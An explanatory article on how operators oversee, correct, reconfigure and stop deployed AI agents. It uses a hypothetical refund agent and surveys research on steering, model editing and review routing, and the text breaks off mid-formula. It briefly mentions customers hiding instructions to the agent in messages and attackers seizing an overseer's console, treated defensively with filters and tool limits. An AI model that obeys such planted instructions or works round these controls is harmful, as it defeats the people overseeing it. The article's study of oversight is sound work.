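# Human control panels for AI systems: how operators correct, reconfigure and stop them, and who checks the operators

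## What the control panel is and who works at it

A control panel for an AI system is the software through which people watch the system while it runs, reject or correct what it produces, change its settings, restore an earlier version or stop it. Organisations use such controls with chatbots, with systems that score job applicants or read medical scans, and with AI agents, which combine a model with tools so that it can take actions in several steps, such as looking up an order and then paying out money. They do so partly because the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and partly because these systems make mistakes that somebody has to be able to correct. An operator is a person with authority to intervene in the running system or change its settings. A reviewer is an operator who judges single outputs or actions.

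A hypothetical company uses an AI agent to decide 10,000 refund requests a day, and the agent gets 1% of them wrong. That is 100 wrong decisions a day, including both refunds the company didn't owe and refusals of refunds it did owe. One team reviews individual decisions, and another can change the agent's settings.

### The parts of a deployed system

The model is only one part of an AI system, though people often use the word for the whole. It is a set of weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds, and it does nothing until other software feeds it text and acts on the result. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) calls this software the harness and divides it into eight components: planning, memory, tools, standing instructions, the sandbox (the technical boundary around the files and networks an agent can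 reach), permissions, checks and logs, and the handling of retries and timeouts.

The refund agent's system prompt, the standing text that the model receives before any customer's message, might tell it to refuse claims made more than 30 days after delivery. Filters screen the customer's incoming messages and the agent's outgoing answers. Tools let the agent read the order database and issue a payment. Permissions determine which actions it may take on its own, which need a person's approval and which are forbidden. A router sends each request to one version of the model or another. Engineers can change most of this without retraining the model. For example, they can audit and update filters while leaving the underlying model unchanged, as *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) points out.

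An instruction is weaker than a permission, though the two can look alike on a settings page. If the system prompt tells the agent never to pay more than €200, the model will probably comply. Gertler and colleagues class such guidance as something the model sees but is not guaranteed to follow; a mandatory check has to be outside the model's discretion. In the refund agent, that check could be a limit in the payment tool, which would block a payment of €201 whatever text the model produced.

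The harness can greatly affect how well a model performs. In one comparison that Gertler and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% on 50 programming tasks with one harness and 12% with another. That is roughly one success against six, and the comparison did not equalise computing effort, so the sixfold ratio is rough. In a firmer test on 169 tasks, researchers kept the model fixed and changed only a package of harness settings, and complete solutions rose from 43 to 72. Both results concern coding agents, and the size of the effect for refunds is unknown. Still, operators can evidently change a system's behaviour substantially, for better or worse, without changing its weights.

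### Several consoles with different owners

The controls for these parts are seldom on one screen. Salesforce, which sells customer-service software, offers supervisors a tab where they can read live conversations between customers and AI agents, see flags about the customer's mood and move a chat to a human colleague. A separate Command Center gives managers a view of the agents as a whole, according to the product descriptions that *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (2025) draws on. At the refund company, reviewers would similarly work through a queue of cases in one tool, while the settings team would edit the system prompt and the payment limits in another. If the company rents its model, the firm that trained it keeps the weights, and the company can't access them from any of its own consoles.

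*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) maps human oversight of an AI system as a security engineer would, with the users, the AI system, the overseers, the overseers' software and the overseers' superiors as separate points. It marks each place where a message passes from someone with fewer rights to someone with more. Users can send inputs and complaints, overseers can correct the system or shut it down, and superiors can instruct the overseers. An attacker who takes over an overseer's console therefore gains far more power than one who takes over a user's account.

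### In, on and out of the loop

"Human in the loop" has a loose meaning and a strict one. Stanford HAI's *What is Human-in-the-Loop?* applies the phrase to any AI system whose operation includes human feedback or intervention. This includes both someone who labels training examples and a manager who could, in theory, overrule a hiring recommendation. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines the person's role by what happens if they do nothing. If the system then produces no decision, the person is in the loop and works as a gate. If the decision goes ahead but the person could have prevented or changed it, they are on the loop and work as a switch.

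Suppose the refund company holds every payment above €200 until a reviewer clicks "approve". When the reviewers are at lunch, no large refund goes out. If the company instead gives them ten minutes to object before it sends the money, large refunds go out unreviewed during lunch, even though the two screens could look almost identical. The scale of automation levels that human-factors researchers have long used puts approval at level 5 and the veto window at level 6, which suggests only a small increase in automation. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between those two levels, and this example supports their view.

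A person is out of the loop when they cannot step in before an action takes effect. Emergency braking in a self-driving car, for example, happens too fast for anyone to correct. Someone can still set the braking sensitivity beforehand, or read the logs afterwards and change how the car brakes next time. Baum and Laux count both as ways of being on the loop over the process, although neither lets anyone correct a single braking decision as it happens. In their example, the labels apply to individual decisions rather than the whole system, so the same driver may have to confirm each lane change, be free to override the route, and have no control at the moment of emergency braking.

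Almost all the practitioners whose interviews *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) analyses agreed that having a person in the loop is the current default, and many expected a move to on the loop as confidence grows. Requiring a person's approval protects nobody if that person approves everything. With an error rate of 1%, a refund reviewer who had to review every decision would see 99 correct ones for each wrong one. This encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-prepared person on the loop may give better protection than a person in the loop who approves everything by habit. Many commercial agents also ask their own users to approve actions as they go, so the reviewer is sometimes someone who never took on the job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that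 this blurs the line between user and overseer.

### Intervention and reconfiguration

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, calls an operator's change to a system an "intervention" if it is temporary and the system then takes over again, and a "reconfiguration" if it is permanent. His main example is a car that parks itself. The driver might pause the manoeuvre until a group of small children has passed, then let the car continue. She might take the wheel and park by hand because the car is about to roll onto the unprotected soil around a tree. Or she might tell the car to change direction further from the obstacle, for this manoeuvre only. These are all interventions, because the car parks in its usual way the next time.

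The knob on the office coffee machine lets someone add more water for a single cup, and the next person still gets the preset amount. If the knob altered the preset, it would reconfigure the machine for everybody, including colleagues who didn't know anyone had touched it. This is a good reason to make interventions expire by themselves in a system with many users. Another is that people forget to undo them. Herrmann's brake assistant for trucks sometimes brakes needlessly when a car joins the motorway close in front, so some drivers switch it off there and occasionally forget to switch it back on. If a button suspended it for a set time, they wouldn't have to remember.

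Herrmann treats frequent, similar interventions as a sign that the system should be reconfigured. For example, a driver who parks beside an unprotected tree once can take the wheel, but a driver whose daily parking space is beside one should have the car adjusted. Suppose the refund agent keeps refusing customers who posted their returns on time, because it goes by the arrival date rather than the postmark. Reviewers might reverse 30 such refusals a day, but the agent would keep making the same mistake, and the reviewers would miss some cases. Changing the agent's instructions might stop these refusals altogether.

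For that to happen, somebody has to be able to see the series of interventions, so Herrmann wants the system to record them and operators to note their reasons. He wants people to then decide whether and how to reconfigure the system, with suggestions from those who intervene most often. I would be cautious about relying on this signal, because a cluster of reversals may also mean that the reviewers have misread the refund policy, and errors that nobody caught don't appear in the record. Herrmann worked out his scheme by analysis and says that nobody has yet built a complete interface of this kind, so no trials show how well it works.

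### Three layers of oversight

Oversight requires people to check single cases and to look for patterns across cases, and these are often different jobs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues for at least three layers of oversight, with examples mainly from hospitals.

The real-time layer deals with single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report for one patient. The systemic layer looks across many cases, often over days or weeks, and changes the system or the way people use it. It includes developers who watch for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy after release, and clinical safety officers who follow the same trends from the hospital's side. The compliance layer consists of the people who enforce regulations and contracts, for instance a hospital compliance officer who reads patient reports and orders the retraining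 of a model. Some faults are visible only across many cases. A radiologist looking at one scan cannot tell whether the tool does worse for one group of patients than for another.

These layers describe roles, and one person can hold several. The radiologist who uses the tool for her diagnosis may also be its real-time overseer, and she passes any odd pattern she cannot fix to the systemic layer. Baum and Laux warn that a person whose work keeps the process running may lack the distance to criticise it, and they suggest placing someone independent in one of the other layers. In the refund company, the reviewers form the real-time layer and the settings team forms the systemic one. Neither team is responsible for checking whether the refusals comply with consumer law, and the company would need to give that task to someone outside both.

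Gaube and colleagues tried their template for documenting the layers in four cases: hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles exposed a risk that neither of two designated overseers would take responsibility. The template can therefore help reveal gaps in a plan, but they ran these exercises themselves and did not measure whether an organisation with all three layers catches more errors than one without.

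### Four conditions for effective oversight

Staffing every role does not guarantee effective oversight. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the view that oversight exists to reduce risk and derive four conditions an overseer must meet. The overseer must know enough about the situation and the effects of an intervention, have the power to change the system or its effects, control their own attention and actions, and have intentions that fit the role. How much of each is enough depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, whereas for a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that a person can disregard the ranking and report the problem to the supplier.

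**Knowledge of the system.** An overseer who has only a few seconds to respond to a warning can press a working override button, but has no time to find out what has gone wrong or which response would help, so pressing it is a guess.

**Power to change the system.** Sterz and colleagues mention a stop button that does not work. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder case from a real workplace. It followed eight tutors on a university statistics course who spent three months reviewing an AI learning assistant's chats with 159 students. The tutors had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of this feedback before it affected students, so it went into the model only once. The tutors doubted that their work made any difference. A redesigned interface made the task more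 stimulating but did not reduce this doubt. The sample was small, and the study recorded the tutors' experience of the work, not how many errors got through, but no change to the interface could have put their feedback into the model more often.

**Self-control.** Watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles may be so uneventful that any normal person's mind wanders. The overseer may then be distracted when they need to act, even though they know the system and have a working button. Ditz and colleagues add the case of an overseer acting under threat, who operates the controls while someone else makes the decisions.

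Overseers also need **fitting intentions**. A racist overseer of a university admissions system could deliberately override its results whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Knowledge, power and self-control would make this overseer more harmful. Poor working conditions can also wear down an overseer's motivation until they stop trying.

Apart from the tutors, these cases are thought experiments, so they show how oversight can fail but not how often it does. The conditions also bear on blame, because Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they have the knowledge, power and self-control to do it. People seem to see their own responsibility in a similar way. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those who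 had one. Assigning a reviewer to a system she cannot affect gives an organisation someone to hold accountable without reducing any risk.

The refund company is partly in this position. Its reviewers read the cases and soon learn about the postmarks. They can reverse the refusal on the screen, but only the settings team can change the instruction that produces the next one, and that team may not have opened a customer's file in weeks.

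## Choosing the controls, from a single decision to the model's weights

The refund company can correct the postmark fault in several places. A reviewer can reverse one refusal. The settings team can change a threshold, remove one of the agent's permissions, rewrite the system prompt or add a filter. Engineers with access to the model itself can also change its internal numbers while it runs (called steering), alter a single fact stored in its weights, or train it further.

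The table lists the controls from most temporary to most lasting. The order is approximate, because a company could remove a filter after an hour and leave a steering setting on for a year. Undoing a control helps only later cases. If a system has refused 400 customers because of a bad threshold, restoring the old threshold does not reverse those refusals.

| Control | What physically changes | When it takes effect | Whom it touches | How to undo it | What else it tends to alter |
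|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding one output | The decision on one case | At once | One customer | Decide the case again, though money may be hard to recover | Nothing in the system |
| Changing a threshold | One number in the software around the model | Next case | Everyone whose score lies between the old number and the new one | Restore the old number | The balance between wrong refusals and wrong payments |
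| Narrowing a permission | A rule in a tool or its access settings | Next attempted action | Everyone whose case needs that action | Restore the permission | The number of unfinished cases that staff must handle |
| Editing the system prompt | Text the model reads before each conversation | Next conversation | Every customer of the agent | Restore the old text | How the model applies its other instructions |
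| Adding a filter | A separate check on incoming or outgoing text | Next message | Everyone whose message matches, rightly or wrongly | Switch the filter off | Harmless messages, some of which it blocks |
| Steering activations | Numbers inside the running model, while the weights stay the same | Next word the model produces | Every conversation with the setting on | Set the strength to zero | Related concepts, fluency, accuracy, relevance |
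| Editing a stored fact | A small change to one weight matrix or a few | When the edited weights go live | Everyone who uses those weights | Subtract the edit or reload the old weights | Similar facts, with damage that grows over many edits |
| Further training | Many weights, or a small add-on to them | After hours or days of preparation and training | Everyone who uses the new version | Detach the add-on or reload the old weights | Potentially any behaviour |

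A company that rents its model from a provider usually has every control down to the filters. Some providers also sell further training as a service, but customers can rarely steer or edit a rented model. A company that runs a model with public weights on its own servers can use all eight controls.

### Six levels of intervention

Herrmann sorts temporary changes into six levels by how much planning they require. Several of his examples come from a warehouse where an AI system orders goods. At level 1, a buyer delays one order until a storm has passed, and only has to decide when to let it go ahead. At level 2, she corrects the order herself or enters data about an emergency. At level 3, she changes a rule or threshold for the current case, so she has to predict what the change will do.

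Level 4 is an experiment. For example, a plant operator who gets a warning that a pump is about to fail might keep a spare ready and let the old pump run to see whether the warning was right. She may then raise the limit that triggers warnings and replay old failures to check that the system would still have caught them. Changes at level 5 apply to a type of future case, and their results come back late. One such change might make certain orders wait until a supplier updates its warranties. At level 6, several linked processes react to the same change. A buyer might hold one order until a court has ruled, although other deliveries depend on that order.

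In the refund company, reversing a refusal is level 2. Suspending the 30-day limit for one region during a postal strike is level 5, and somebody has to plan for parcels that arrive after the strike ends. Herrmann did not measure effort, and effort is a poor guide to harm, since a reviewer can approve a €5,000 refund with one click. The levels still separate choosing a control from choosing how long to use it. The same threshold is an intervention if operators use it only during the strike, and a reconfiguration if they keep it indefinitely.

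### Changing the software around the model

Suppose the refund agent gives each request a fraud score between 0 and 1 and refuses everything above 0.8. Of its 100 daily errors, 60 are refusals of honest customers and 40 are payments to dishonest ones. Raising the threshold to 0.9 might reduce the wrong refusals to 40 and increase the wrong payments to 75, for a total of 115 errors a day. The company might still prefer this if it loses a customer with each wrong refusal and €20 with each wrong payment. Moving the threshold does not make the agent better at telling honest customers from dishonest ones.

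Permissions suit actions that must never happen, but they need careful wording. An agent barred from issuing a €300 refund might issue two of €150, so the limit has to apply to the customer's total. Cases the agent can't finish go to people, so the company needs enough staff to deal with them.

An edit to the system prompt takes minutes and reaches every customer. The model reads the new sentence together with all the old ones, and the combination may have unintended effects. Adding "Go by the postmark" would correct the postmark fault, but it could also lead the agent to demand a postmark from customers whose parcels went by courier and never had one.

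A filter that blocks any promise of compensation would stop the agent from inventing vouchers. It would also block a reply that correctly quotes the company's compensation policy. Since the filter only blocks, the company has to decide what the customer sees instead.

### Steering a model's activations

A language model works on text in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each of its layers, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, the activation. In the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, each list has 5,120 numbers. Steering adds another list of the same length at one or more layers:

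h' = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v is a direction that represents a concept, and α is the strength. The later layers then process h' as if the model had produced it on its own. The weights do not change, and when α is zero, the model behaves as before.

The simplest way to find v uses two sets of text. Suppose engineers want a more apologetic refund agent. They collect replies that apologise and replies that do not, run the model on both sets, and subtract the average activation of the second set from that of the first to get v. The subtraction removes whatever the sets have in common but keeps accidental differences, so if the apologetic replies are also longer, v will partly represent length. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, used 72 examples of each kind per concept and scaled v to a length of 1. Engineers can also learn v by freezing the model's weights and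 adjusting v until the model, with v added, gives a high probability to the example replies.

Sparse autoencoders find directions without anyone choosing a concept first. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. Researchers usually label a feature by having a language model read the passages where the feature is most active and describe what they share. At that point, nobody has tested what changing the feature's strength does.

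The right size for α depends on the model. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured activations with an average length of about 1,577 in a small Qwen model and about 35 in an 8-billion-weight Llama model. They therefore varied α up to 1,000 for Qwen and up to 10 for Llama. A strength of 10 would have little effect on the Qwen model, so an operator can't reuse one model's setting on another.

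A large α damages other abilities for two reasons. The first is overlap. If the model reads some other concept along a direction u, the reading after steering is

u · h' = u · h + α(u · v)

The other concept also shifts, in proportion to α, unless u and v are at right angles. According to the leading theory, a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so many of their directions can't be at right angles to each other.

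The second reason is crowding, in which the added vector weakens the information already in the activation h. In the Qwen model, activations for the text the model is writing have a length of only about 840. Adding a vector of length 1,000 at right angles gives an activation of length √(840² + 1,000²), or about 1,306. Later layers rescale activations to a standard length before using them, which leaves everything that was in h at about 64% of its former strength. Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering made answers less relevant to the request with every method they tested.

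### Editing a stored fact

A language model also stores facts in its weights, where nobody can look them up like rows in a database. Suppose a model learned in training that a shop accepts returns within 30 days, but the shop has since extended this to 45. Model editing is an attempt to change that one association without affecting the rest.

The usual target is a matrix W that turns an input vector k into an output vector Wk. Editors treat k as a key that encodes the subject, here the shop, and Wk as the value the model retrieves for it. They first search for a value v* that makes the model answer "45 days". They then replace W with

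W' = W + (v* − Wk*)uᵀ / (uᵀk*)

where k* is the key for the shop and u is a vector that the editors choose. For the shop's own key, W'k* is exactly v*. The added term is the product of one column and one row, which mathematicians call a rank-one change. In a square matrix with 5,120 rows, 10,240 numbers are enough to describe a change to 26 million weights.

For any other key k, the output shifts by (v* − Wk*) times uᵀk / uᵀk*. Editors choose u so that this fraction stays small on ordinary text, but it can't be zero for every input. Similar subjects tend to have similar keys, so the new return period may also appear in the model's answers about another shop. The edit can also leave conclusions that depend on the fact unchanged. For example, the model might give the new period correctly and still turn away a parcel on day 40.

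These leaks add up. Suppose each edit disturbs some unrelated input by 1% of the edit's own size. After 1,000 edits in random directions, the total disturbance is about 32% of the size of one edit (√1,000 × 1%). If the disturbances all point the same way, it is ten times the size of one edit. Later edits can also disturb earlier ones, so facts that the editors corrected first may become wrong again. A return period is better kept in the system prompt or a database, where staff can read the number and change it without editing the model.

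### Further training

In further training, engineers show the model examples and adjust its weights in small steps to make the desired answers more probable. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it: W' = W + BA. Engineers can later remove B and A to restore the original model, whereas after full fine-tuning they need a saved copy of the old weights.

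Training can improve a skill that is hard to describe in an instruction, such as reading handwritten return slips. The model also learns whatever else the examples have in common. If the examples are past decisions by reviewers who were harsher on customers with poor English, the model will probably be harsher on them too.

### Tests of prompting, steering and training

Wu and colleagues compared these methods on two open models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with 2 and 9 billion weights. They used each method to make the models include an unrelated concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in the answer to an ordinary request. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero, so a fluent poem about the bridge would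 score zero if the user had asked for a soup recipe.

Prompting, with another language model writing a prompt for each of the 500 concepts, did best, with an average of 0.89. LoRA scored 0.62. The best steering method, which learned v by training, scored 0.54. Steering with the difference between two averages scored 0.24, and steering with sparse-autoencoder features scored 0.17. Full fine-tuning scored 0.68, but it was tested only on the smaller model and 20 concepts. Prompting improved from about 0.7 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, and no steering method gained nearly as much.

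Bad labels may explain part of the poor result for sparse autoencoders. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled features of the larger Gemma model with the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They kept the 50 best matches and tuned the strength of each feature separately. On several forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA had in the earlier test, though the two tests used different concepts, so the comparison is loose. The features still did worse than prompting, which also improved with the simpler labels. Jørgensen and Hansen object that prompting has an unfair advantage, because developers train these models to follow instructions. That matters for judging sparse autoencoders as a scientific tool, but an operator can still benefit from that training.

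Steering also tends to work less well on more specific requests. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested three models of 7 to 9 billion weights on targets at three levels of detail, such as sounding enthusiastic (broad), using celebratory emphasis (narrower) and including the word "hooray" (narrowest). On the 9-billion-weight Gemma model, steering by the difference between averages scored 2.76 out of 4 on the broad targets and 0.07 on the narrowest. The best steering method's score fell from 2.94 to 1.72, while prompting stayed at around 3. On broad personality traits alone, steering did about as well as prompting. A refund policy consists largely of narrow requirements, such as a date, a sum and specific wording.

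These scores don't measure the model's knowledge or reasoning. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that takes a plain-language request and picks the features and strengths. Two Llama models had to answer 171 multiple-choice exam questions while being, for example, funny, empathetic or concise. Auto Steer changed the behaviour more than prompting did, scoring 3.34 against 2.98 out of 5 on the 8-billion-weight model. But accuracy was lower with Auto Steer than with prompting, at 46% against 66% on that model and 73% against 87% on the 70-billion-weight model.

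The request to be "educational and accessible" lowered accuracy the most, leaving the smaller model with 25% of answers correct, about the same as guessing among four options. Part of the drop came from replies without a usable answer, which counted as wrong. Prompting for the same 14 behaviours did not reduce accuracy on either model.

Later methods have narrowed the gap with prompting. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) proposes steering that imitates a prompt's effect and varies in strength from token to token. It reports results that compare favourably with prompting on the AxBench test, although prompting remained better on a test of more complex instructions. The widest comparison so far, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), covered 23 methods on the two Gemma models and added tests of knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to misuse. One version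 of the imitation method raised the presence of the concept by 1.30 points out of 2 on the larger model, more than prompting did. Its average loss over eleven side effects was 0.12, with each measure's range scaled to 1. Every steering method that had a stronger effect than prompting also did more damage overall.

That overall figure gives all eleven side effects equal weight, so a company that cares mostly about one of them could rank the methods differently. Yang and colleagues also found that some weak settings improved untargeted abilities, so weak steering is not always harmful, but its effects are hard to predict.

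On the smaller model, training with LoRA raised the presence of the concept by 1.08 points and lowered relevance to the request by 0.30, both on two-point scales. A prompt tailored to each concept raised presence by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11. Wording matters a good deal, since replacing the tailored prompt with one standard sentence cut the gain to 0.77 and increased the loss to 0.30. When the requests were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, the concept was usually about as present as in English. But relevance fell more than in English for 11 of 13 methods, including the tailored prompt, whose loss rose to 0.20. A refund company that tests a change only on English messages could miss this drop in relevance.

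All these tests used open models far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, and language models did much of the scoring. Working a bridge into a soup recipe is also an unusual task, and results on it are weak evidence of how well a company could train a model on thousands of its own refund decisions. For changes of tone, emphasis or wording, the evidence favours trying a prompt first.

### Sliders and dashboards

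An operator can write "be a little warmer" in a prompt, however, but can't set how much warmer the replies become. Because α is a number, designers can put it on a slider, and several groups have built interfaces that do this.

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early dashboard called TalkTuner. A panel beside the chat showed what a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model had apparently inferred about the user's age, gender, education and social status, with a percentage for each. The designers got these percentages by training linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the activation and turn it into a probability. The user could also pin an attribute, for example by setting gender to "male". The software then added a vector to the activations in ten layers, and the chatbot answered again.

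To test the pins, the designers wrote 30 questions for each attribute and had the chatbot answer each one twice, with opposite settings. GPT-4 matched the replies to their settings in 93% to 100% of cases, but it only had to tell opposite extremes apart, and guessing would have been right half the time. The test also didn't measure whether the pins changed anything else, such as the facts in a reply. When someone asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first offered direct and connecting flights. With the user's social status set to low, it claimed that there were no direct flights.

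In the user study, 19 people, mostly students or researchers, talked with the system. They liked seeing the panel, said that it gave them more control and used it to uncover biased answers. *Steerable Chatbots* (2025) compared three steering interfaces with ordinary prompting on the larger Gemma model. In one, people chose between replies and the software adjusted the steering strength to match their choices. In another, the software inferred the adjustment from their messages. The resulting chats reflected people's stated preferences.

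*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) lets the software choose the sliders. This writing tool runs a small Qwen model several times on the same prompt and finds the one to three directions in which its activations vary most. A second model then names them. Each slider comes with sample text from both ends, and the writer can see which words have changed and reset everything with one click. Because the automatic labels may be wrong, Mallavarapu and Gu treat each one as a hypothesis about what the slider does.

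Sixteen people compared the tool with a prompt-only version. They reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with the sliders, and about the same success. Fifteen said they wouldn't have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. This is good evidence that sliders help people discover what they want from a draft. However, new text took almost 15 seconds on average to appear after someone moved a slider. The writers could also read each result before using it, which nobody could do with 10,000 refunds a day.

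### Whether a slider matches its label

A label usually records what a feature responds to, but an operator needs to know what the feature causes, which can be very different. Wu and colleagues found that a linear probe ranked passages with a concept above passages without it about 94% of the time, but the same direction scored only 0.10 out of 2 for steering. In TalkTuner, the probes that read a user's age most accurately, at 98%, succeeded in changing it for 27 of 30 questions, while a second set with 96% accuracy succeeded for all 30.

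Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen examined a feature labeled "AI self-disclaimer" in the small Qwen model. It is most active when the model writes that, as an AI, it has no feelings or experiences. Without steering, 87.5% of answers to questions about the model's identity contained such a disclaimer. At a strength of 500, the model replaced the disclaimers with the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. At 1,000, there were no disclaimers, although an operator would expect a higher setting to produce more of them.

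A similar feature in the smaller Gemma model gave a cleaner result. When the researchers turned it down, the model stopped disclaiming and began to speak as a collective "we". Another Qwen feature responded steadily, as a slider should. A search of the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no further coherent switches, but most of the text was already becoming incoherent at the strengths where a switch might have appeared, so it is still unknown how common these switches are.

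Sliders that are harmless one at a time can do damage together. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three Qwen features whose labels concern philosophy, disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and car-repair instructions intact. When all three were suppressed, 7 of 72 answers were grammatical instructions with the content missing, though the combined push was no larger than a strong push on one feature. Random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount produced this failure in 6 of 2,400 answers. The three features together evidently support something that none of their labels mentions.

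Researchers commonly check steered text with programs that look for repeated loops and abnormal length. These programs did not flag text whose vocabulary had shrunk to a third of its normal variety, so an operator who relied on them would have missed this damage.

More encouragingly, Jørgensen and Hansen found that their labels described surprisingly well what features caused, even when they chose the labels only by what the features responded to. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) reports tests on a driving model in which researchers edited images to add a stop sign or a pedestrian, or to turn a green light red. They noted which features reacted and then amplified them. Features that reacted more strongly to the edit tended to change the braking more in the expected way. The match may be better partly because braking is a single quantity and easier to measure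 than tone of voice.

Engineers may be able to weed out some poor sliders before using them. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, found that a feature's position among its neighbours partly predicts how strongly one must push it to get an effect. Given one easy feature and one hard one, their measures would pick the easy one 61% to 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) looks for similar warning signs of side effects. Such forecasts can shorten a list of candidates, but an error rate of at least 18% is too high to approve a control on a forecast alone. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on interpretability research, uses steering to distinguish features that control a behaviour from those that merely accompany it.

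A labelled slider therefore works as labelled in some cases and over part of its range, and an operator can find out which only by moving it and measuring the results. Suppose an engineer offers the refund company a slider labelled "patience". The team could run several thousand past requests, for which it knows the right decisions, at every slider strength in both directions. People who don't know the setting would judge how patient the replies are. The team would also count correct decisions, check the variety of the vocabulary and repeat the runs with the other sliders moved. Pushing the model equally hard in a random direction makes a useful comparison, because if the replies change in the same way, the label doesn't explain the slider's effect.

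A preview of one reply, as in the writing tool, can show a change of tone but not a doubling of wrong decisions from 1% to 2%. Even 100 test cases would contain about one error before the change and two after it, a difference that could easily be chance. After testing, the team should limit the slider to the range it has tested.

### Matching the control to the fault

If the agent has misjudged one unusual case, a reviewer should override that decision and leave the settings alone. If the agent is refusing requests based on the arrival date, the team should add a sentence to the system prompt, with an exception for couriers. But they should first check that the agent can see the postmark. If the order database doesn't record it, instructions and training won't help until someone adds the field.

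If the agent refuses too many honest customers whose fraud scores are just above the threshold, raising the threshold is the right control, provided the company has decided how many extra wrong payments it will accept. A limit on payment size belongs in the payment tool. If customers hide instructions to the agent in their messages, a filter can catch some of these instructions, and the payment limit caps the loss from the rest.

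If the agent's replies are curt, the team should try changing the prompt first. Steering is worth considering if the company runs its own model, prompts have failed and tests show that the slider doesn't change the agent's decisions. The team should correct an outdated return address in the database, and edit the weights only as a last resort. Further training makes sense when the agent keeps failing at a skill despite clear instructions and complete data, and the company has enough reliable examples to teach it.

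If wrong payments increase and nobody knows why, the team can withdraw the agent's permission to pay and send its proposed refunds to reviewers. The reviewers keep the money in the company's account while the engineers look for the cause.

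## Deciding which cases reach a person and what the screen shows

Sending every proposed refund to a reviewer works as an emergency measure, but the company couldn't keep it up. At four minutes a case, a reviewer with six productive hours a day gets through 90 cases, so reviewing 10,000 cases in a day would take 112 reviewers. The company therefore has to choose which cases go to reviewers and what information the screen shows about each one.

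### Ways to route cases

An approval gate holds an action until a person allows it. If every action has a gate, a person sees each one before it takes effect. This suits a new agent that handles a few dozen cases a day, because the company also learns how often its staff disagree with the agent. It fails when reviewers see so many sound cases in a row that they stop reading.

A company can instead put gates only on risky actions, such as payments above €200 or changes to a customer's bank details. This rule is easy to write and limits the damage from any one mistake, but it lets through small errors, which can add up. If the agent overpaid 2,000 customers by €15 each in one day, the company would lose €30,000, possibly without any payment reaching the gate.

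Another option is to review the cases in which the agent seems uncertain. The software might use the probability the model gave its answer, run the model several times to see whether the answers agree, or check for missing documents. If these signs reliably predict the agent's errors, people review the cases where errors are most common.

Random sampling picks cases regardless of how risky or uncertain they are. It finds few errors, but they are representative of the agent's mistakes, including kinds nobody expected.

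People can also watch the agent work and interrupt it. Customers don't have to wait, and someone watching may notice a sudden run of refusals in one town even if each refusal looks normal by itself. But 10,000 requests in an eight-hour day is about 21 a minute, too many to read, and some payments can't be recalled.

The table applies the first four methods to the refund agent, on the assumption that reviewers catch 70% of the wrong decisions they see and overturn 5% of the sound ones. Without review, the agent makes 100 errors a day.

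| Cases sent to reviewers | Cases a day | Errors among them | Reviewer hours | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 667 | 525 |
| Payments above €200 | 400 | 4 | 27 | 117 |
| Cases flagged as uncertain | 500 | 60 | 33 | 80 |
| A random sample | 500 | 5 | 33 | 121 |

### Why review removes so few errors

The 500 flagged cases contain 60 of the day's 100 errors. Reviewing them takes 33 hours, a day's work for six people. The reviewers correct 42 of the errors and miss 18. They also wrongly overturn 22 of the 440 sound decisions, and they never see the other 40 errors. That leaves 80 wrong decisions, only 20 fewer than without review.

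The other three methods increase the number of errors, because sound decisions so greatly outnumber wrong ones. Let p be the share of wrong decisions in the queue, c the share of these that reviewers catch, and w the share of sound decisions that they wrongly overturn. Review reduces the number of errors only if

p × c > (1 − p) × w, which means p > w / (c + w)

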